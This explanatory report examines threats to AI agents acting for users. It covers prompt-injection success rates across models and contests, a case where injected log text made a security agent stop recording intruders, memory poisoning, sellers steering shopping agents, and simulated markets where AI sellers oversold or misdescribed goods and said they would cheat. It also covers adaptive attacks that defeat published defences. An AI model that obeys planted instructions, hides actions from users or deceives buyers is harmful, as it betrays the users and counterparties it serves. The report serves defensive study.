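Some contamination between sites can happen without injection. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list animals that a fictional Alice liked by combining facts from pages the researchers had visited earlier. A false claim on one of those pages could have ended up in the list. Similarly, a user who once opened a fake bank page could later ask the agent for her bank's phone number and get the criminal's. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, at the same university, also reports that hostile text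 in an agent's memory files can affect later sessions as well as the current one.

Restoring the same-origin policy wouldn't be enough, because whether data moves between websites is a poor guide to what an agent should do. A user may want the agent to copy a flight time from an airline's site into a calendar, which moves data between sites. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a different defence, gives an example of harm within a single site. A message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile there. The same-origin policy wouldn't block this, because the address never leaves the site, even though anyone can now read it.

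### How often attacks succeed in tests

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the agent does what the adversary wanted. Anthropic publishes more of these rates than most developers, and the rates vary greatly with the set-up.

| Model | What the agent was doing | What the figure counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Coding, using tools, operating a screen | One attempt | 0.2% |
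| Claude Opus 5 | The same | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browsing | Before extra safeguards | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | One attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
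| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Browsing | Share of attacks, no extra safeguards | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browsing | Share of attacks, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The first three rows come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, and it replaced an older test on which Claude models had reached nearly perfect scores. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the comparison. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, and less than half as often against Opus 5. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company.

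Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some kinds of malicious instructions, a weakness the injection scores don't show.

The benchmark is the best basis here for comparing companies, because it tests every model the same way. It isn't fully independent, though, since Anthropic helped develop it and published the comparison. Such close cooperation is common in the field. For example, staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and both government institutes helped write the report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026).

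Comparing companies from their own documents is even harder. VentureBeat tried in June 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Because a company can avoid embarrassing figures by publishing nothing, the agent with the highest published attack success rate isn't necessarily the weakest.

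Attack success rates can be hard to compare even when they come from one company. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a screen, as VentureBeat reported. The reported rate for browsing rose from 8% for Opus 4.5 to 31% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic may have counted successes differently or made the test harder. For Opus 4.5, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted the share of attacks that worked. Counting the share of environments with at least one success would have produced a higher rate.

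The most encouraging figure is for Opus 5, against which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports it alongside OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. If the scenarios are a fair sample of what agents meet, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. They probably aren't, since a real attacker can look for a case that the test missed. The number of attacks in a test also doesn't show how thorough it was. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

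An attack with a low success rate can still succeed many times, because many agents can read the same page. If 100,000 agents read a page with an attack that works 0.2% of the time, about 200 of them will obey it. Adversaries who can also retry and learn from each failure will succeed more often.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have started to use the technique. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reports that they are developing tools for it. The broadest survey comes from Ox Security, which examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. These included MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, and agent skills, which add instructions for particular tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* summarises the results:

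- Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (a related attack that works through an agent's tools). A smaller share, 16%, ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them.
- Among flagged agent skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.
- 44% of the flagged skills told agents to send data out.

These are shares of the components that Ox had already flagged, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are hostile. They also measure only what people have published, not how many agents loaded it or what happened next. Ox sells security products, so it has an interest in the threat looking large. Still, the survey shows that hostile instructions have reached the places where developers get components for their agents.

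Clubic reports a more specific case from Adrien Merveille, a technical director at the security firm Check Point. A company had agents read its security logs for signs of an attack. Intruders wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, which the logs recorded. After reading the instruction, the agent stopped recording activity from the intruders' address for a while, and the intruders later sent a message telling it to resume. They didn't need access to the agent because its job was to read whatever visitors sent. Merveille did not name the company, so the case is hard to verify.

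Most of the other well-known cases are demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four from roughly ten days in July 2026. In one, the firm Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could fake a click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. That attack doesn't depend on persuading the model, so better resistance to injection wouldn't stop it. Memory poisoning, in which an adversary plants a false fact or instruction for the agent to recall later, has also occurred mainly in researchers' demonstrations so far. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says this gives organisations time to prepare.

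Documented harm is therefore small compared with the number of successful demonstrations, though none of these accounts gives a total for money lost or people affected. The harm may be small because few agents can yet spend much without approval, in which case the low losses are weak evidence of what would happen if users gave them more authority. Some harm may also go undocumented because successful attacks can be hard to notice. The intruders in Merveille's account used the agent to keep themselves out of the logs, and a traveller whose agent booked A because a page falsely listed B as sold out would probably think that B had sold out.

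## Counterparties with their own goals

A counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side of a transaction, with its own interests. It can mislead the user's agent without giving it a command. For example, a seller might falsely list a flight as sold out just to sell a different one. Every purchase has a counterparty, so the agent would face this problem even if the web had no hackers.

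The traveller whose *w* is $40 should book flight B. If a travel agency earns more on A, it can steer her agent towards A in several ways.

- False claims: the agency gives A's layover as 3 hours instead of 14. A then seems to cost her $1,520, against $1,770 for B, so the agent books A. Its true cost is $1,960.
- Selective disclosure: the agency gives A's fare and leaves out the layover. An agent that assumes a typical layover of 4 hours arrives at $1,560 and makes the same mistake, although everything it read was true.
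- Pressure: a notice says that the last seat at $1,400 will go in five minutes. An agent that believes this may book A before it has found B.
- Offers shaped to the agent's habits: the agency learns that agents of this kind favour the top of a page, or take the first suitable offer, and makes sure that A is there.

The agent can know *w* exactly and still lose her $190 in any of these ways.

### Bargaining and fraud

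Much of what a counterparty does against the user's interests is ordinary business. A seller may open at $1,800 when he would accept $1,500, refuse to name his lowest price, or walk away, and the user's agent can use the same tactics. Both sides normally hide the worst price they would accept. An agent that reveals its user's limit has bargained badly, but nobody has defrauded the user.

Fraud means deceiving the other side about what it is getting, for example by lying about a flight's layover or offering a phone that the seller doesn't own. Failing to mention the layover is a borderline case, and how the law treats it depends on the country and the seller.

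False claims and hard bargaining call for different defences. An agent can detect a false claim about a layover by checking the airline's timetable. But it can't look up whether the seller would have accepted $1,500, so it needs a rival offer or more skill at haggling.

### A market of simulated restaurants

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market with language models on both sides. The researchers work at Microsoft and Arizona State University. In one version, customers' agents order from Mexican restaurants, and in another they hire contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. Her gain from a purchase is

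gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything she asked for and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. A meal without the live music she wanted therefore counts as money thrown away. A purchase has these steps:

1. The customer's agent searches the listings.
2. It asks some of the businesses about prices and features.
3. The businesses' agents reply and send priced proposals.
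4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers when the search returned the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary text search, and longer lists of results reduced gains further. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

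To test manipulation, the researchers added one of five tactics to a business's description.

| Tactic | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| False authority | Invented restaurant awards and certificates |
| False popularity | An invented review and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers |
| Fear of rivals | Warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
| Simple injection | A fake system instruction always to choose this restaurant |
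| Strong injection | A fake emergency notice that rivals were closed or under investigation |

The first three are old sales tricks that also work on people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, but Gemini was weaker against the strong injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and false claims about awards and popularity worked particularly well on the two small models.

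The better models of late 2025 could evidently discount a boast in capital letters. But the five tactics were crude, and Zhan and colleagues found that plain, factual-sounding prose misled agents more than showier styles did. None of the tactics was a false statement about a feature the customer had asked for, which is the lie that would harm her most. A restaurant would need only an ordinary sentence falsely promising live music to reduce her fit to zero.

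Every model, including those that resisted boasts, tended to accept the first proposal it received, so a business could gain an advantage without deception by responding first. First proposals won 60% to 100% of the time, and third proposals hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, larger than any other competitive factor they measured. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, with first proposals winning 60% of the time and third proposals 13%, a ratio of 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions.

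Suppose the agency that prefers flight A has a server fast enough to always answer first, and the user's agent takes the first proposal 60% of the time and otherwise books B. The user with a *w* of 40 then loses $114 on average. If the agent always takes the first proposal, she loses the full $190.

The researchers conclude that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell, but this goes a little beyond what they tested. The three businesses in the companion experiment on search order were identical, and if they were identical here too, the customer lost nothing when her agent took the first offer. The decline with longer lists is better evidence of harm, since the researchers suspect that it came partly from agents accepting poor early proposals. A developer could probably remove most of the advantage of replying first by having the program hold back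 proposals until several have arrived, though purchases would take longer.

### Selling to an agent's habits

Sellers and platforms can also influence an agent through the layout of a shop page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to pick a good one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each separately. The table gives their estimates for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

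| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models favoured the top row. With Claude or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller who moved up from the bottom row could roughly double the price without losing sales, while with Gemini the seller could raise it by 17%. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and the effect persisted when they received a ranked list of data instead of a page. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one.

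Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of search results had little effect on the choices of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their agents saw only three businesses and could write to all of them before choosing, whereas the agents on the shop page had to choose at once from eight different products. An agent that questions every business on a short list has less reason to rely on the order.

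Allouah and colleagues then tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product's description. They gave a second model the product's features and every competitor's share of sales, and asked it to make the description more appealing to the buying agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after, with product positions shuffled the same way in both sets. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the pairings of model and product type. In the rest it was often large, reaching 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini as the buyer.

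If the rewritten text is true, the seller has done nothing wrong, but he has changed what the agent buys without changing the product or its price. The experiment tested only one rewrite by one seller, and if all eight sellers did the same, their gains might cancel out.

The agents also made plain mistakes. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. The researchers did not run the same experiments on people, though they note that human shoppers also favour products near the top. The agents also had almost no information about what the user wanted, since "a typical person" has no stated preferences. When told to prioritise price, the agents responded more strongly to price and less to the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained. This suggests that sellers have somewhat less influence over an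 agent that knows more about its user.

### One tablet, two buyers

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents trade with one another in a second-hand market and checked what the agents promised against what they owned.

1. The researchers set up three markets of 100 agents. GPT-5.5 ran every agent in one market, GPT-5.4-mini in another and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the third. The agents traded for 30 simulated days, with starting goods drawn from a public sample of eBay listings.
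2. They copied each market as it stood on day 30 and put one of five tested models in charge of the same 20 agents. The other 80 kept the original model.
3. The 20 agents received ordinary instructions, ordinary instructions with sales targets and deadlines, or ordinary instructions followed by orders to exploit other traders, for example by selling goods they didn't own.
4. Each copy ran for seven more days. Three markets, five models and three sets of instructions gave 45 continuations.

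The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. All five tested models still tried to promise one item to several buyers, 71 times in total. In one case, GPT-5.5 promised its only tablet to two people. The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the agent has to track its own commitments. Some of these failures may therefore have been poor bookkeeping, though a buyer loses out either way. Attempts rose to 107 when the agents were given targets and deadlines, although the new instructions didn't ask them to break the rules.

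The next table shows how often the platform recorded a deal as completed even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. Each figure is a share of all the deals the tested sellers had committed to.

| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
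| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.4 followed the harmful orders most readily, with its attempts to overstate an item's condition rising from 2 to 677. The figure for GPT-5.4-mini barely changed, but honesty doesn't explain this, since the model tried to list goods it didn't own 22 times under both sets of instructions. A user can choose her own agent's model, but she usually won't know which model the seller uses or what the seller has told it to do.

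Average simulated earnings rose from $20 a week per agent to $33, mostly through sales of goods the sellers never had. Wang and colleagues recalculated these figures assuming that any inspection before the buyer confirmed would have revealed a missing or overstated item and led the buyer to refuse it. Earnings then rose only from $17.65 to $18.18, which suggests that cheating was profitable in this market because buyers couldn't see what they were getting.

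### What a buyer's agent can check

Buyers' agents inspected goods 16,396 times, and 16,357 of the results matched the seller's description. But the inspection tool returned a quality score stored with the listing and did not check the item the seller held. If the seller had no such item, the simulator drew a score from within the range the seller had claimed. The platform recorded 83% of committed deals as completed when the tested agents were instructed to exploit others, close to the 86% under ordinary instructions.

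In 38 deals from the exploitation runs, the score was lower than the seller had claimed. Buyers cancelled 31 of these deals and completed six. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents act on unfavorable information when they receive it. The platform also logged 2,319 warnings about sellers' stock but never showed them to buyers.

A check is worth little if the seller controls the answer, but a reliable one can be worth a lot. The value-of-information calculation shows this for a phone that costs $200 and is worth $240 to the user, assuming she loses the whole $200 in a bad deal.

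| Share of bad deals | Expected gain from buying unseen | Expected gain with a reliable inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | $3 | $34 |
| 33.4% | −$40 | $27 |

Buying unseen stops being worthwhile when more than one deal in six is bad. The example exaggerates the loss from an overstated phone, which still has some value, and the two rates come from a simulation. But it shows why an agent that can't verify the goods may do best to buy nothing, even if it knows exactly what its user wants.

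A buyer's agent can also lose the chance to refuse goods by confirming a deal too early. Traders in all three base markets confirmed some deals before the item was due to arrive or the buyer had inspected it, and in the DeepSeek market 321 of these early confirmations went through in 30 days. Boasting did much less harm. Other traders received 282 claims about reputation that the platform's records didn't support, and the researchers found no case of anyone acting on one.

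### Sellers told only to make a profit

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers that, unlike the exploiters in BazaarBench, had no orders to exploit. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller could produce good or poor units and advertise either kind as good. Buyers saw the seller's ratings but learned the true quality only after paying.

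| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good unit as good | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor unit as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor unit as good | $6 | −$4 |

The instructions made profit the seller's only objective and stated that it could advertise any quality, regardless of what it had produced. They allowed the seller to cheat but did not direct it to.

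Each round, the researchers also asked the sellers two-option questions about weaknesses in the rating system. Every seller said it would switch to selling poor goods in a final round after which its reputation would disappear. When asked to imagine having many bad reviews, sellers chose to start again under a new identity 63% of the time. In 43% of answers, sellers said they would sell poor goods at the start, before buyers knew anything about them.

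These answers measure expressed intent, and the questions were leading. The question about the final round offered a choice between selling poor goods for profit and remaining honest, although a seller can also sell poor goods and honestly label them as poor. The question about a new identity stated that the seller's bad reviews came from its own past fraud.

The sellers deceived buyers less often than their answers suggested. On average, 46 of the 357 sales in a run, or about 13%, were deceptive. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so regardless of ratings, so a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale. The 13% is not directly comparable to BazaarBench's 15.4% under ordinary instructions, because it counts false advertising by agents that were allowed to mislead, while BazaarBench's figure counts missing or overstated goods from agents that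 were told to be truthful.

Lei and colleagues also ran a version in which a seller could stake $8 on its claim that a unit was good. A buyer who received a bad unit could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller then lost the stake. If buyers challenge a share *p* of such sales, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* exceeds a quarter. Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of 462 per run, and both sides made more money. The stakes helped much less when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices.

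### Real goods and unequal agents

Unlike these simulations, the staff market that Anthropic ran in December 2025 involved real goods, which colleagues handed over in person. Their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some agents said false things. One invented a house move to explain a slow reply, which gained its user nothing. Anthropic said the market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial, so it shows what happens when one agent simply bargains better than another.

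The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same participants completed about two more deals when they had Opus. Opus earned more as a seller, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less for the same item, when the average price was about $20. One seller sold a broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and for $65 through Opus.

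The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Colleagues exchanged goods only from one of the all-Opus markets, so the comparison between models uses deals that agents agreed to but nobody carried out. However, participants didn't know which market was real when they rated the results. Anthropic adds that agents chose which deals to pursue, so Opus may have found better deals as well as bargaining harder over the same ones.

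### How far the simulations carry over

The simulated markets have no courts or ordinary refunds, and a seller's identity matters less in them than a real business's does. The customers' agents in *Magentic Marketplace* don't learn from a bad meal. BazaarBench gives traders ratings and a history, but it follows the tested agents for only a week and includes no disputes or physical deliveries. In the GPT-4o market, ratings didn't affect sales, and a seller could eventually erase them by starting again. Wang and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of fraud on a live platform.

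These gaps probably exaggerate how much cheating pays. A real seller who lists phones he doesn't own risks having to refund buyers, losing his account, or worse. Such safeguards seem to matter in the simulations too. In BazaarBench, nearly all the extra earnings from exploitation disappeared when inspection was assumed to be effective, and in the GPT-4o market, stakes cut deceptive sales by more than two-thirds.

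Lasting identity is a limited safeguard because it deters a seller only while he plans to stay. Lei and colleagues cite earlier research on human eBay sellers, whose negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site. Real sellers can also keep changing their approach, and may use negotiation tactics that no researcher thought to include.

The findings about agents' habits depend less on the missing institutions, because a court won't help a user whose agent accepted the fastest offer or preferred the top row. The seller broke no rule. Most of the shopping results come from models released in 2025, and the exact preferences will change with each model, as Gemini's did, but a seller can repeat the experiments on whatever agent is current. Refunds also depend on the user noticing that something went wrong. Someone who receives an empty box will complain, but the colleagues whom Haiku represented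 didn't know that Opus would have got them a better price.

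## Why tests predict poorly against an adaptive adversary

An adaptive adversary observes the agent or its defences and changes its behaviour in response, like a seller who studies the current agent and adjusts his offers to it. Ordinary testing does not account for such changes. A tester collects cases, counts the failures and expects a similar failure rate later. This works if future cases resemble the test cases, as they roughly do when the difficulty is a confusing date picker.

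Suppose a developer tests an agent on 1,000 differently worded fare pages, each offering flights A and B, for a user whose *w* is $40. The agent correctly books B on 990 of them. On the other ten, something in the wording leads it to book A, which costs the user $190. If she comes across such pages at random, she loses $1.90 per booking on average. But a booking site that earns more on A can try wordings until it finds one of the ten, and then show that page to every agent, costing each agent's user $190.

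The agent's average loss on these pages is $1.90, and its worst-case loss is $190. Fixing five of the ten bad pages would halve the average loss and make the site search about twice as long to find a bad page, but the worst-case loss would still be $190.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go is an extreme example of the difference. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays far better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

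The opponent that beat the Go program KataGo lost even to amateurs. It won by tricking KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones, a danger that human players easily learn to see. Human experts copied the trick and beat several superhuman programs with it.

KataGo's developer has included positions from this "cyclic" attack in the program's training since December 2022, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others by training new opponents against each.

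| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's computing power, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 92% | 8% |
| The same, against a new kind of attack | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81% | Under 5% |
| The same, against the ninth round's attacker | 90% | 26% |

The third defence, a different type of neural network, also lost to cyclic attacks. The first two defences, which used extra training, had worked against the attacks included in that training. The first never lost to the original opponent, and the second lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A developer who tested only against those attackers would have thought the problem nearly solved.

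The defences made attacks harder. The ninth attacker's win rate fell from 90% to 42% when the program searched much further ahead before each move. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports a similar drop for another attacker, from 65% to 27%.

A Go program should have been easy to defend, because the rules allow few moves and the researchers knew which weakness to fix. An agent that reads web pages can encounter almost any text. But the Go attackers could query an unchanging copy of the program as often as they liked while they trained. Someone attacking a commercial agent may be able to do much the same by signing up as a customer, but only until the company updates the agent.

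### From one attempt to a hundred

An adversary who gains nothing from his first attempt can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*), the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and warns that it may not fit adaptive attacks or tasks that differ in difficulty.

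The figure is lower when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, and after 100 attempts on each task it has still succeeded on only 1% of tasks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between with a success probability that varies across tasks according to a beta distribution. The middle column below applies their model with an average success rate of 1% and a shape parameter of 0.4, a value they use in a simulation.

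| Attempts per task | Tasks broken if all are equally hard | Tasks broken if difficulty varies | Tasks broken if 1% always fall and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 1% |

Feng and colleagues studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A test that allows one attempt can therefore rank attacks, or defences, in the wrong order.

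An adversary's chance of success also rises with learning, because an adversary who finds a wording that partly works will try similar ones next. Large public competitions show both effects. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

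Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attack attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. Attacks actually succeeded in 13 of the 37, or 35%. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which accounts for some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

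When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An adversary might need 200 attempts to find an attack that works on Opus 4.5, but can then expect it to succeed about half the time. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the contest, with success rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, so a developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will get a reassuring result that is weak evidence that the model is secure.

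In an earlier contest, held in March and April 2025, over 60,000 of 1.8 million attempted attacks succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that all 22 models failed at least once on every forbidden behaviour. The organisers then selected attacks that had worked well and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them for most models. Opus 4.5 resisted attacks in 24 scenarios in the later contest, which suggests some progress, although the tasks differed and the later contest added the concealment requirement.

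More capable models did not reliably resist attacks better in either contest. Both contests also gave participants help that criminals may lack. In the later one, participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test multi-turn attacks.

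### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Learning theory has a formal version of the problem. A learner chooses an action X<sub>t</sub> in each of *T* rounds and suffers a loss f<sub>t</sub>, which may depend on everything it has done so far. Regret is the usual measure of how well it learns. It compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single action *y*, while keeping the opponent's behaviour as it was:

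regret = max<sub>y</sub> E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> f<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>t−1</sub>, X<sub>t</sub>) − Σ<sub>t</sub> f<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>t−1</sub>, *y*) ]

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses much of its meaning if the opponent reacts, because a different action would have provoked different behaviour. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have suffered if it had played *y* from the start and the opponent had responded to that:

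policy regret = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> f<sub>t</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>t</sub>) ] − min<sub>y</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> f<sub>t</sub>(*y*, …, *y*)

For example, an agent books the same trip every week for a year. Each week it can pay the listed fare or ask for a discount. The airline never grants a discount, but if the agent pays the first fare without asking, the airline concludes that the user doesn't care about price and adds $50 to all 51 later fares, whatever the agent does. An agent that always pays without asking has no regret, because asking in any particular week would have saved nothing. Its policy regret is 51 × $50, or $2,550, because an agent that always asked would never have paid the surcharge.

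A useful guarantee would be that policy regret grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee this against every adaptive adversary. Any learner takes some first action with a probability *p* above zero. The adversary can impose the maximum loss in every later round if the learner takes that action, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss then grows in proportion to *pT*, while always choosing a different action would have led to no loss.

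Randomising between the two possible first actions doesn't solve the problem, because at least one of them has a probability of 50% or more. If the airline punishes that one, the user's expected loss is at least $1,275 over the year.

A guarantee is possible if the adversary has a limited memory, meaning its behaviour depends only on the learner's last few actions. The learner can then repeat one action for a while, see how the adversary settles down, and try another. If the airline remembered only four trips, the agent could ask for discounts on ten trips in a row, pay without asking on the next ten, and compare the later fares in each block. For a fixed list of actions, Arora and colleagues get a bound on policy regret proportional to *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks slowly. Cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds, and few users book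 that many flights.

Harder settings require more restrictions on the adversary. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers games in which each action also changes the situation the players face next. Learning in these games can be infeasible even against an adversary with limited memory, and it is also hard if the adversary changes how it responds over time. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) therefore assumes both a limited memory and a fixed rule for responding. Assistants learning what a user wants face the same difficulty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) assumes an oblivious adversary, one that ignores what the user and the assistant do, because a reactive one can force regret proportional to *T* in some of these games.

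The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds without assumptions about the adversary, but it doesn't imply that agents must lose. Its adversary loses nothing by punishing the learner, whereas an airline that overcharges by $50 may lose the booking.

### Retesting published defences

Replaying old attacks against a new defence has the same flaw as ordinary regret, because it assumes that attackers would have behaved the same way if the defence had been in place. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers, and adapted their attacks to each one. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

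| Defence | What it does | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

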